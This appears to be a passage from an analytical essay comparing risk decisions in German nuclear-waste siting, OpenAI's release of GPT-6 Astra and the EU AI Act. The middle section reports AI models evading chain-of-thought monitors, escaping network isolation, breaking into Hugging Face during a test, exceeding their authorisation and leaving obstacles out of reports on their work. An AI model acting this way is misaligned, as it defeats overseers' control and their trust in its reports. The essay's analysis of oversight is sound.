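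The climate dialogue did worse on both counts. It had separate forums for citizens, interest groups, municipalities and states, which sent 25 delegates to a joint committee. Business associations opposed binding measures, which put them at odds with almost everybody else. They increasingly withdrew and lobbied the government directly. Two research institutes supplied studies, but participants largely ignored them, and many found them too numerous and complex. Only about half of the almost 100 suggestions had support from all sides, and these were often the vaguer ones.

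The environment ministry included some bolder suggestions in its first draft, such as eating less meat. Other ministries and business lobbyists then had them removed. The government had promised to tell the participants what it did with their suggestions but never did, which frustrated people in every camp.

Krick attributes the commission's success partly to its design. Its members had different roles, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, and the politicians who took part could later defend the result in parliament. Members also spent far more time on the work, which was a full-time job for most of them in the final year.

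The two bodies also had very different tasks. The commission had to agree on criteria and a procedure, whereas the dialogue had to distribute the costs of cutting emissions. Krick acknowledges this and suggests that the dialogue might have done better with a procedural task. Equally, the commission might well have collapsed if it had had to name the site, since every state government could support a fair search while hoping that the waste would go elsewhere. The comparison is good evidence that a forum can combine expertise with participation when it writes rules, but much weaker evidence that such a forum can decide who should bear a loss, particularly since Krick studied only two cases and chose both because they looked promising.

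### What participation settled and what it left open

The commission settled the criteria for comparing sites, the stages of the search and the public's role in it. Its geological criteria closely resemble those that AkEnd had proposed about 15 years earlier. AkEnd's scientists had worked alone, and politicians ignored their report even though it was respected. The commission included the opposing camps, and its similar ideas became a law with support from nearly every party. Participation does not fully explain this difference, because the decision to abandon nuclear power had changed the politics in the meantime.

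The procedure also settled the dispute over Gorleben without requiring either camp to give in. The commission's report kept Gorleben in the search but gave it no priority. When BGE applied the criteria in September 2020, it did not include Gorleben among the 90 areas it considered worth examining further.

Those 90 areas covered about 54% of Germany. By 27 October 2026 BGE had reduced this to less than 5%, according to ZDFheute's *Atommüll*. The criteria rule out areas with mining damage, past volcanic activity or earthquake risk. The rock must also keep radioactive material away from groundwater paths to the surface and conduct heat away from the waste. BGE considers distance from cities only later, as WNOZ's *Weniger als fünf Prozent Fläche im Rennen für Atom-Endlager* explains. Residents can challenge how BGE applies these criteria, but their opposition does not affect whether the rock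 is suitable.

Geology alone does not determine how good a site has to be. German law requires a comparison of sites, though a country could reasonably accept the first one that met a strict safety standard. BGE's *Press release No. 02/26* (2026) describes "Category B" areas, which should be well suited but which the company sets aside because only the best areas can continue. Comparing sites takes longer, but it gives people in the chosen region a better answer when they ask why the waste should go there.

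Parliament still has to decide which regions to explore, which sites to examine more closely and where to build. The commission also left it to a separate body to decide who pays. Under the resulting arrangement, the nuclear companies contributed €24.1 billion and taxpayers will have to cover the rest.

### A date that keeps moving

The law originally aimed for a site by 2031, which was already unrealistic in 2017, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Deutschland*. In 2024 the Öko-Institut, a research institute, estimated in a study for BASE that the search could last until 2074. An environment ministry draft in March 2026 contained no target date. The stated reason was that a deadline was incompatible with a search for the best possible site, as Deutschlandfunk's *Atommüll-Endlager* (2026) reports. The minister, Carsten Schneider, told parliament that he had not known about the draft and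 wanted the search to go faster. On 1 July 2026 he announced a new target of 2050 at the latest.

The 2050 date is a political target that depends on changing the law. The ministry, BMUKN, has written that it cannot reliably say how long the search will take, because that depends on how many regions BGE has to explore and how long any lawsuits last. BGE plans to propose the regions at the end of 2027.

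Schneider wants to save time mainly by dropping the exploratory mines, which could shorten the search by more than 20 years. Lieber reports in *Atomkraft* that the repository expert Klaus Fischer-Appelt objects that exploration from the surface is always less accurate, so the chosen site is more likely to prove unsuitable during licensing. Angelika Spieth-Achtnich of the Öko-Institut replies that the plan could still save time and money even if engineers had to dig a mine at the final site. Licensing and construction would then take from ten to more than 35 years.

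### Evidence from other cases

Claims that participation improves decisions often rest on *Democracy in Practice* (2002) by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, which Renn and Schweizer cite for their view that participants come to trust one another. Beierle and Cayford reviewed 239 published cases of public participation in American environmental decisions over about 30 years. They scored each case on whether participation brought public values into the decision, improved its quality, resolved conflict, built trust in institutions and informed the public. Most cases scored reasonably well. Intensive processes such as negotiation and mediation did better than public hearings, and much depended on how motivated the participants were and how willing the agency was to respond.

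In a related 2002 paper, Beierle examined the quality of the decisions and found some evidence in most cases that participants had improved on the status quo or contributed new information, ideas or analysis. This is encouraging, but researchers may be more likely to write about processes that went well, and Beierle and Cayford had to rely on what those researchers chose to report. Few of the cases could be compared with a similar decision made without participation.

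A newer review, *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?* (2023) by Jens Newig and colleagues, covers 305 cases from Western democracies. Overall, decisions made with more participation set stronger environmental standards, and giving participants real power was the most consistent factor. This partly answers the fear that participation leads to weak compromises, but stronger standards are not a neutral measure of quality, since an industry that has to pay for them may consider the decision worse. Agencies may also share power more readily where people already agree on strict protection.

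Both reviews suggest that participation often helps and that its design matters a great deal. They offer less evidence about a national search that will last for decades and in which most participants hope the site will be elsewhere.

### Objections to deciding with the public

Participation takes time, and delay can be dangerous. About 1,800 containers of highly radioactive waste stand in 16 surface stores. The storage licences run for 40 years because the authorities expected a repository to be ready by then. According to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the first licence, at Gorleben, expires in 2034, and all will have expired by 2047. Spieth-Achtnich warns that nobody can reliably predict how long the containers' safety systems will last.

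The exploratory mines account for much more of the expected delay than any public meeting. In slides for a public forum, the environment ministry maintains that it can speed up the search without reducing participation or safety (BMUKN, 2025). Deciding on Gorleben from above was not fast either, since decades of work there produced no repository. Still, nobody can know whether a quick decision in favour of a less contested site would have succeeded, and the regional conferences may yet add delays.

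Participants are rarely typical of the population. Women, younger people and poorer people were underrepresented at the commission's events, and most participants came from organised groups. Inviting people at random only partly corrects this. The climate dialogue's organisers telephoned 75,000 citizens, of whom 472 took part, and highly educated older men were still overrepresented. Future generations, who will live with the waste for longest, cannot take part.

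Defenders of participation can reply that a forum does not need to have the same makeup as the population if it brings out all the important concerns and elected politicians make the final decision. This is a good answer for a forum that collects arguments, but a weaker one if politicians cite the forum's agreement as proof of what the public wants.

Organised interests may also dominate the discussion, because they can pay people to attend for years. The White Paper's conditions for fair inclusion, which Renn and Schweizer repeat, address this danger. They require organisers to involve every relevant group, enable all of them to contribute and give everyone a fair chance to speak, in addition to joint framing and a link to the authorities. The commission met most of these conditions reasonably well. Its fixed seats prevented any one group from outnumbering the others, and no single group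 could block the result under the two-thirds rule.

Such rules cannot stop a powerful group from leaving, as the business associations did in the climate dialogue. They left because they expected to achieve more by lobbying ministers. A government can make leaving less attractive by involving the ministries and parties from the start, as the commission did, and by refusing to renegotiate the results in private afterwards.

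Critics also doubt the participants' technical judgement, and Krick's findings partly support them. Everyone interviewed agreed that politics had mattered more than academic merit in choosing the commission's scientists, most of whom had no strong research record. Members read studies of Gorleben selectively, and late political changes left the report slightly inconsistent. But the commission also consulted about 100 outside reports and questioned external experts, so laypeople did not have to do the geologists' work. Specialists broadly accepted the commission's criteria.

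The White Paper also sets conditions for closing a debate. Participants should have dealt properly with all the arguments, tested factual claims against agreed standards, considered everyone's interests and made their value judgements explicit. The planned change to the law will show whether the government respects these conditions when it reopens a settled question. In *Keine Absenkung des Schutzniveaus des Standortauswahlgesetzes* (2025), BUND rejects any reduction in participation or legal protection for the sake of speed. The national oversight body wants milestones in the law and has asked for a "very transparent" revision, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Endlagersuche* (2026). For the exploratory mines, a transparent revision would mean the government stating how much certainty about the rock it is willing to give up to finish 20 years sooner.

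## GPT-6 Astra: a release decided by its developer

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra is a frontier AI system, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Two days before the release, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could break into many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. In the disputes over hormones, GM crops and nuclear waste, ministers, the European Commission or a parliament made the final decision. For Astra, OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the test results and decided that the remaining risk was low enough to release the model. Later that month, it used the same authority to hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

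### From test results to a decision

The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards or a halt. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm and defines two levels for each. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a danger with no ready precedent.

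| Tracked capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
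| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research completely |

If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At Critical, it also needs such safeguards during development. It must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical, so OpenAI itself sets the condition for resuming development.

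The process starts with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and its staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deeper study, perhaps by outside experts. The scores alone do not determine this decision, because the group also applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. A separate Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

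The advisory group cannot block a release. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI makes several framing assumptions before it tests a model. It tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion because persuasion did not meet these criteria. A model that slowly made political debate more dishonest would therefore not trigger the framework, and neither would a cyberattack costing one billion dollars, although OpenAI has other policies for lesser harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*,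 a companion document for the company's legal duties, does cover harmful manipulation. The harms considered therefore depend partly on whether OpenAI or a legislator selects them.

The most important value judgement is in the words "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI gives no figure for the risk it would tolerate, so the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive have to interpret the phrase for each release.

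### August: acting before the facts were certain

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and assessments by experts. OpenAI deliberately left open whether Astra had actually reached that level.

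The decision to act on that evidence was a value judgement. OpenAI treated a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, which is the precautionary ranking of errors. It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, so it also judged that the benefit of continuing the others under those requirements justified the risk. It made both judgements alone, although it promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests.

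An incident in July had already made OpenAI more cautious. During an OpenAI test of their hacking skills, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause affected some of Astra's training.

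OpenAI described the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run and a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It had since extended the monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's leadership decided whether the old research environments were secure enough, which was mostly a factual question, and also how much money and delay better security was worth, which facts alone could not settle.

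At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It apparently did not do so in time, since it judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its assessors, the preparedness team, in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

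### September: the Critical designation and the release

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, independently supports this judgement. Irregular tested the model for OpenAI and also found a sharp increase in cyber capability.

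In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". This statement combines a factual judgement, that Astra refused harmful requests much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stayed within its instructions more reliably, with a value judgement, that the remaining failures were tolerable. Experts who agree on how often a safeguard fails could still disagree about whether to release the model.

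By then OpenAI had also partly lifted the pause. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The framework allowed OpenAI to continue developing a Critical model once it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged them adequate.

Deciding who gets access is another value judgement. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Ordinary users would get a model that refused requests to use those capabilities. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including by people trying to protect their own systems, and to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. It therefore ranked preventing misuse above convenience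 for the time being. It justified the release partly by the benefit to defenders, who could find and repair flaws before attackers used them.

The rollout began on 3 September with selected organisations, according to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). The restriction was meant as a first stage. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI already called Astra the most capable model it had "broadly deployed".

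The overview also reported an important weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, which relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI emphasised that these results came mainly from such artificial tests, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall. These are good reasons to think the immediate danger was limited, but OpenAI still had to judge whether it could release a model while one of the main ways of supervising it was getting weaker, and it decided that it could.

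On 9 September, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's technical report. Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. The revised section explains that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. The correction was candid, but OpenAI made it six days after releasing the model, a decision the evidence was supposed to support.

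### What the UK AI Security Institute found

On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software or a service that the real target relies on.

OpenAI had reported that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope and had called it its "most aligned model to date". Both findings can be correct, because the institute and the company put the model in different situations, and a model may behave better than its predecessor in some situations and worse in others. Simulated attacks also do not show how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use, with all its safeguards running. But the findings depend heavily on the choice of test,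 much as EFSA's conclusions about GM crops depended on the choice of comparison.

The institute made only a factual judgement. Under the Preparedness Framework, an outside finding does not automatically affect a release. OpenAI must review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but it decides what counts as reasonable evidence. It also decides whether a model needs outside testing, and promises such testing only "when available and feasible".

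### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In another training incident on 20 September, a research model bypassed its network isolation through a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

In late September, OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its scope and authorisation, and with how it reported its work to users.

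Testers can investigate how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, but deciding how often is too often requires a value judgement. OpenAI's leadership made that judgement under the same framework that had allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. Giving up a planned product in a highly competitive market counts in the company's favour. However, the public learned only that the company had a limit on such behaviour, not what the limit was.

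OpenAI proposed a more systematic approach on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about a system's risks. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

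OpenAI resumed releasing models of this class on 5 November, when it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber. It built this model to find and exploit security flaws, and also rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find hundreds of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and that the makers of the Firefox browser had begun to release fixes. This is the best evidence so far for the defensive benefit that OpenAI cites. The same capability would be just as useful to an attacker, so the value of the release depends heavily on whether OpenAI has chosen its customers well.

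GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. OpenAI rated it High for AI self-improvement and tightened monitoring and containment. It was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released outside the company. thezvi credits OpenAI for admitting the High rating but doubts that the precautions would be enough if they were really needed.

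OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported on its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of such reporting. GPT-6.2 may still have been a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, but the published comparison is with GPT-6, so outsiders cannot tell from it how GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed.

The next day, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described safety reviews at three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. These changes address a gap, since both the Hugging Face break-in and the September incident happened before any release. The same people are still in charge. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

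### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". To use the new clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. It did not invoke the clause in its September announcements about Astra.

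Other developers have also made their commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, does not promise a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets the company consider a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what competitors' models already make possible.

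Such clauses rest on serious arguments. If one company stops and a less careful one continues, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, withholding it may mainly deprive legitimate users. But the clauses let each developer treat its competitors' conduct as fixed, even though its own conduct influences theirs. Several releases might each add little risk but together add a great deal. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the competitor limits the resulting race to relax safeguards, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

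These clauses also change the value judgement. A company that promises to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate treats some risks as intolerable regardless of what others do, while one that considers only marginal risk asks whether its own contribution is tolerable. The people exposed to the total risk may care much more about whether that total is tolerable.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. The most common gaps included the lack of a stated numerical risk tolerance and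 of a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

The study supports the complaint that developers leave the tolerable level of risk vague, but it scores only their written rules, and a company may ignore its rules or be more careful than they require. Each overall percentage also depends on how much weight the researchers give each criterion. Developers could object that numerical limits suit industries with long accident records better than AI, where each model may behave in new ways. That is a good reason to doubt precise estimates of the risk, but a company can still say how much risk it would accept. The scores also predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and the events around Astra.

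### Technocratic or decisionist?

On a technocratic reading, OpenAI's experts decide on scientific grounds whether to release Astra. The company defines the thresholds in advance, its researchers test the model, and the results trigger safeguards or a halt. A rule written before the results are known has two advantages: it is harder to relax when a launch is near, and it applies equally to every model. Astra offers some support for this reading, because a few days of test results in August were enough to make OpenAI restrict work on an important product.

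But several of the main decisions do not fit the technocratic style. The two-week training pause followed a break-in rather than a test score. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct, which none of the published thresholds measures. The framework treats good conduct as one possible safeguard but does not specify how good it has to be. Even deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires judgement beyond the scores, and the chief executive may reject the experts' recommendation.

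The decisionist reading explains these features better. Researchers and the Safety Advisory Group assess the capability and the safeguards, and the chief executive then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Food regulators described the same sequence to Millstone's team, but with an official making the decision instead of a company executive. OpenAI's board is somewhat like a legislature that can overrule a minister.

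The analogy fails in two places, the first being the assessors' independence. EFSA is separate from the Commission, whereas at OpenAI the decision-maker heads the leadership that appoints the advisers. The Red Book committee did not think assessors needed a separate organisation, so this closeness alone is not necessarily a decisive flaw. But it was writing about public agencies, whose decisions courts and legislatures could examine.

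The second is accountability. Weber gave the choice of values to politicians because they had to answer for it in public. OpenAI's chief executive answers to a board, and less directly to investors and customers. In its August and September posts, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not name the person who accepted the remaining risk. Readers can work out from the framework who was responsible, but citizens who disagree with that person's choice cannot vote on it.

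The arrangement is therefore decisionist in structure, although OpenAI often describes it in technocratic language. The phrase "sufficiently minimize", for example, makes a choice about tolerable risk sound like a measurement. Publishing the thresholds in advance also resembles the transparent style, but in that style accountable officials set the framing assumptions. Codex would have them first consult everyone with an interest. OpenAI drew on feedback from academics, other experts, industry bodies and the US government. In December 2025 it also planned a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. These groups offer useful expertise, but they do not represent the people an attack would harm.

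### The case for letting developers decide

Developers know their models better than anyone else. OpenAI's researchers can examine the training data, compare successive versions of a model and inspect its internal activity. An outside agency would need the same access and comparable specialists, and would have to build both up while the technology changed. OpenAI itself found the evidence of Critical capability in Astra and published it within a day of reaching its conclusion, well before the release.

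Developers can also decide quickly. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra immediately after its first warning about the model and released it less than four weeks later. The EU's procedure for maize 1507 began in 2001 and was still deadlocked in 2017. A procedure that slow would be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months. Delay can also do harm if a model could help defenders repair flaws that criminals are already looking for.

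The argument from control is perhaps the best of the three, because many safeguards work only inside the developer's own systems. OpenAI's researchers train the model to refuse, and its monitors inspect the model's reasoning and interrupt suspicious activity. Under rules that OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A regulator that ordered a shutdown would depend on the company to carry it out that fast.

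These arguments show that developers must take part in the assessment and run the safeguards, but not that they should decide how much risk other people must bear. Pioneer knew its maize better than EFSA did, but nobody concluded that Pioneer should authorise it. The need for speed is a better argument for letting a company decide in an emergency than at an ordinary launch, since a company could be free to stop a model at once and still need somebody else's agreement to release it.

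OpenAI's knowledge is also incomplete. It did not foresee the Hugging Face break-in, and AISI's simulations gave a different impression of Astra's conduct from the company's own. Both facts weaken the claim that the developer's assessment is enough, though neither shows that a public agency would have done better.

### No mandate, and a stake in the outcome

No electorate or parliament gave OpenAI the task of deciding how much risk of a cyberattack a hospital or a bank should tolerate. Customers can refuse to use Astra, but an attack can also harm people who are not customers. Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test that led to the break-in. Other businesses, such as carmakers, also impose some risk on strangers. But carmakers work within safety standards and liability rules that public authorities set, and the harms that OpenAI tracks are catastrophic by its own definition.

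OpenAI also gains from releasing models. Bloomberg reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and planned to go public the following year, while Anthropic was days from its own stock market debut. A minister may also have improper motives, as the protectionism charge in the hormone dispute shows. But a company's interest in selling its product is legitimate and permanent, so even honest decision-makers have a conflict of interest at every release.

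California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, makes a harsher accusation in a lawsuit the state filed in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. A court has yet to test these allegations.

Developers can answer that a disaster would ruin them, so their interests largely coincide with the public's. OpenAI's pauses and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra support this to some extent, since both were expensive. But a company bears only part of the harm that an attack does to strangers, and it receives most of the profit from being first. It may therefore accept a risk that the public would refuse, even if it wants to avoid a catastrophe. A competitor's progress makes accepting that risk more tempting, which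 is why the clauses on marginal risk matter so much.

OpenAI's main response has been to admit outside assessors. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study alignment, monitoring and other safeguards with access to some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use. Apollo will place a team of six in the company for four months and publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

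The publication terms are probably stricter than an independent inspector would want. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The terms protect trade secrets but still let a determined assessor signal a problem.

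Outside assessors can correct a company's factual judgements, and their reports make it harder for the company to present a convenient value judgement as a factual finding. But the assessors have no more of a public mandate than OpenAI does, and under OpenAI's framework the chief executive still decides whether the risk they describe is worth taking.

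## General-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, public officials take part in the kind of decision that OpenAI made alone for GPT-6 Astra. Companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU must assess and reduce the risks, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine them. Nearly 1,000 participants helped prepare a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can comply. The system combines elements of several styles of decision-making, but each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, and officials mostly check that decision afterwards.

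### Which models pose a systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can do many different kinds of task. Its provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. The Act defines this as a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that depend on those models. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

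A general-purpose AI model can be classified as posing systemic risk in two ways, according to the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic calculations). A provider can contest this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The second is a decision by the Commission that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, its training data and the computing power used.

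Computing power is a convenient test because a company can estimate how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. But it measures those capabilities only indirectly. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, warns that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete, because models have also improved by using more computing power when they answer a question. The Commission's power to designate a model partly addresses this problem. In a recital to the Act, available from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, legislators also called the figure an initial threshold that should change with the technology, and wanted the Commission to consult scientists, industry and civil society about it.

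Choosing 10²⁵ as the threshold required a value judgement as well as a forecast. A lower figure would burden more companies whose models turn out to be harmless, and a higher one would exempt more models that turn out to be dangerous. Legislators made that choice openly and before any assessment, as the transparent style recommends.

### What their providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, organise deliberate attempts to find its weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure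 from cyberattacks. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these additional duties.

Providers' general duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes this year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code of Practice covers how to test a model in much more detail than the duties do, but it largely leaves providers to decide how much risk may remain.

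### Drafting the Code of Practice

According to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*, work on the Code began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including providers of AI models, other businesses, civil society groups, academics and independent experts. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting and four working groups. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were responsible for the safety and security chapter.

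The Code of Practice went through three drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the commitments were refined after comments on the second draft but the objectives stayed the same. It lists a survey and workshops for providers among the planned channels for collecting opinions in the final round. The Code was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July.

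Companies thought the drafts of the Code went too far. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. Technology businesses pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act itself, but it refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

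Campaigners thought technology companies had too much influence over the EU's AI Code of Practice. A report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, concluded that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies concerned. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants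 influencing EU's AI Code*).

The complaint about access has some basis, since the drafters announced workshops for providers. There was reason to hold them, because providers know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. It is harder to tell how much the companies changed the text. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so the final version may still have contained much that it disliked. But a large number of participants does not make a process fair, since a thousand people can send comments while a few companies discuss the wording with officials.

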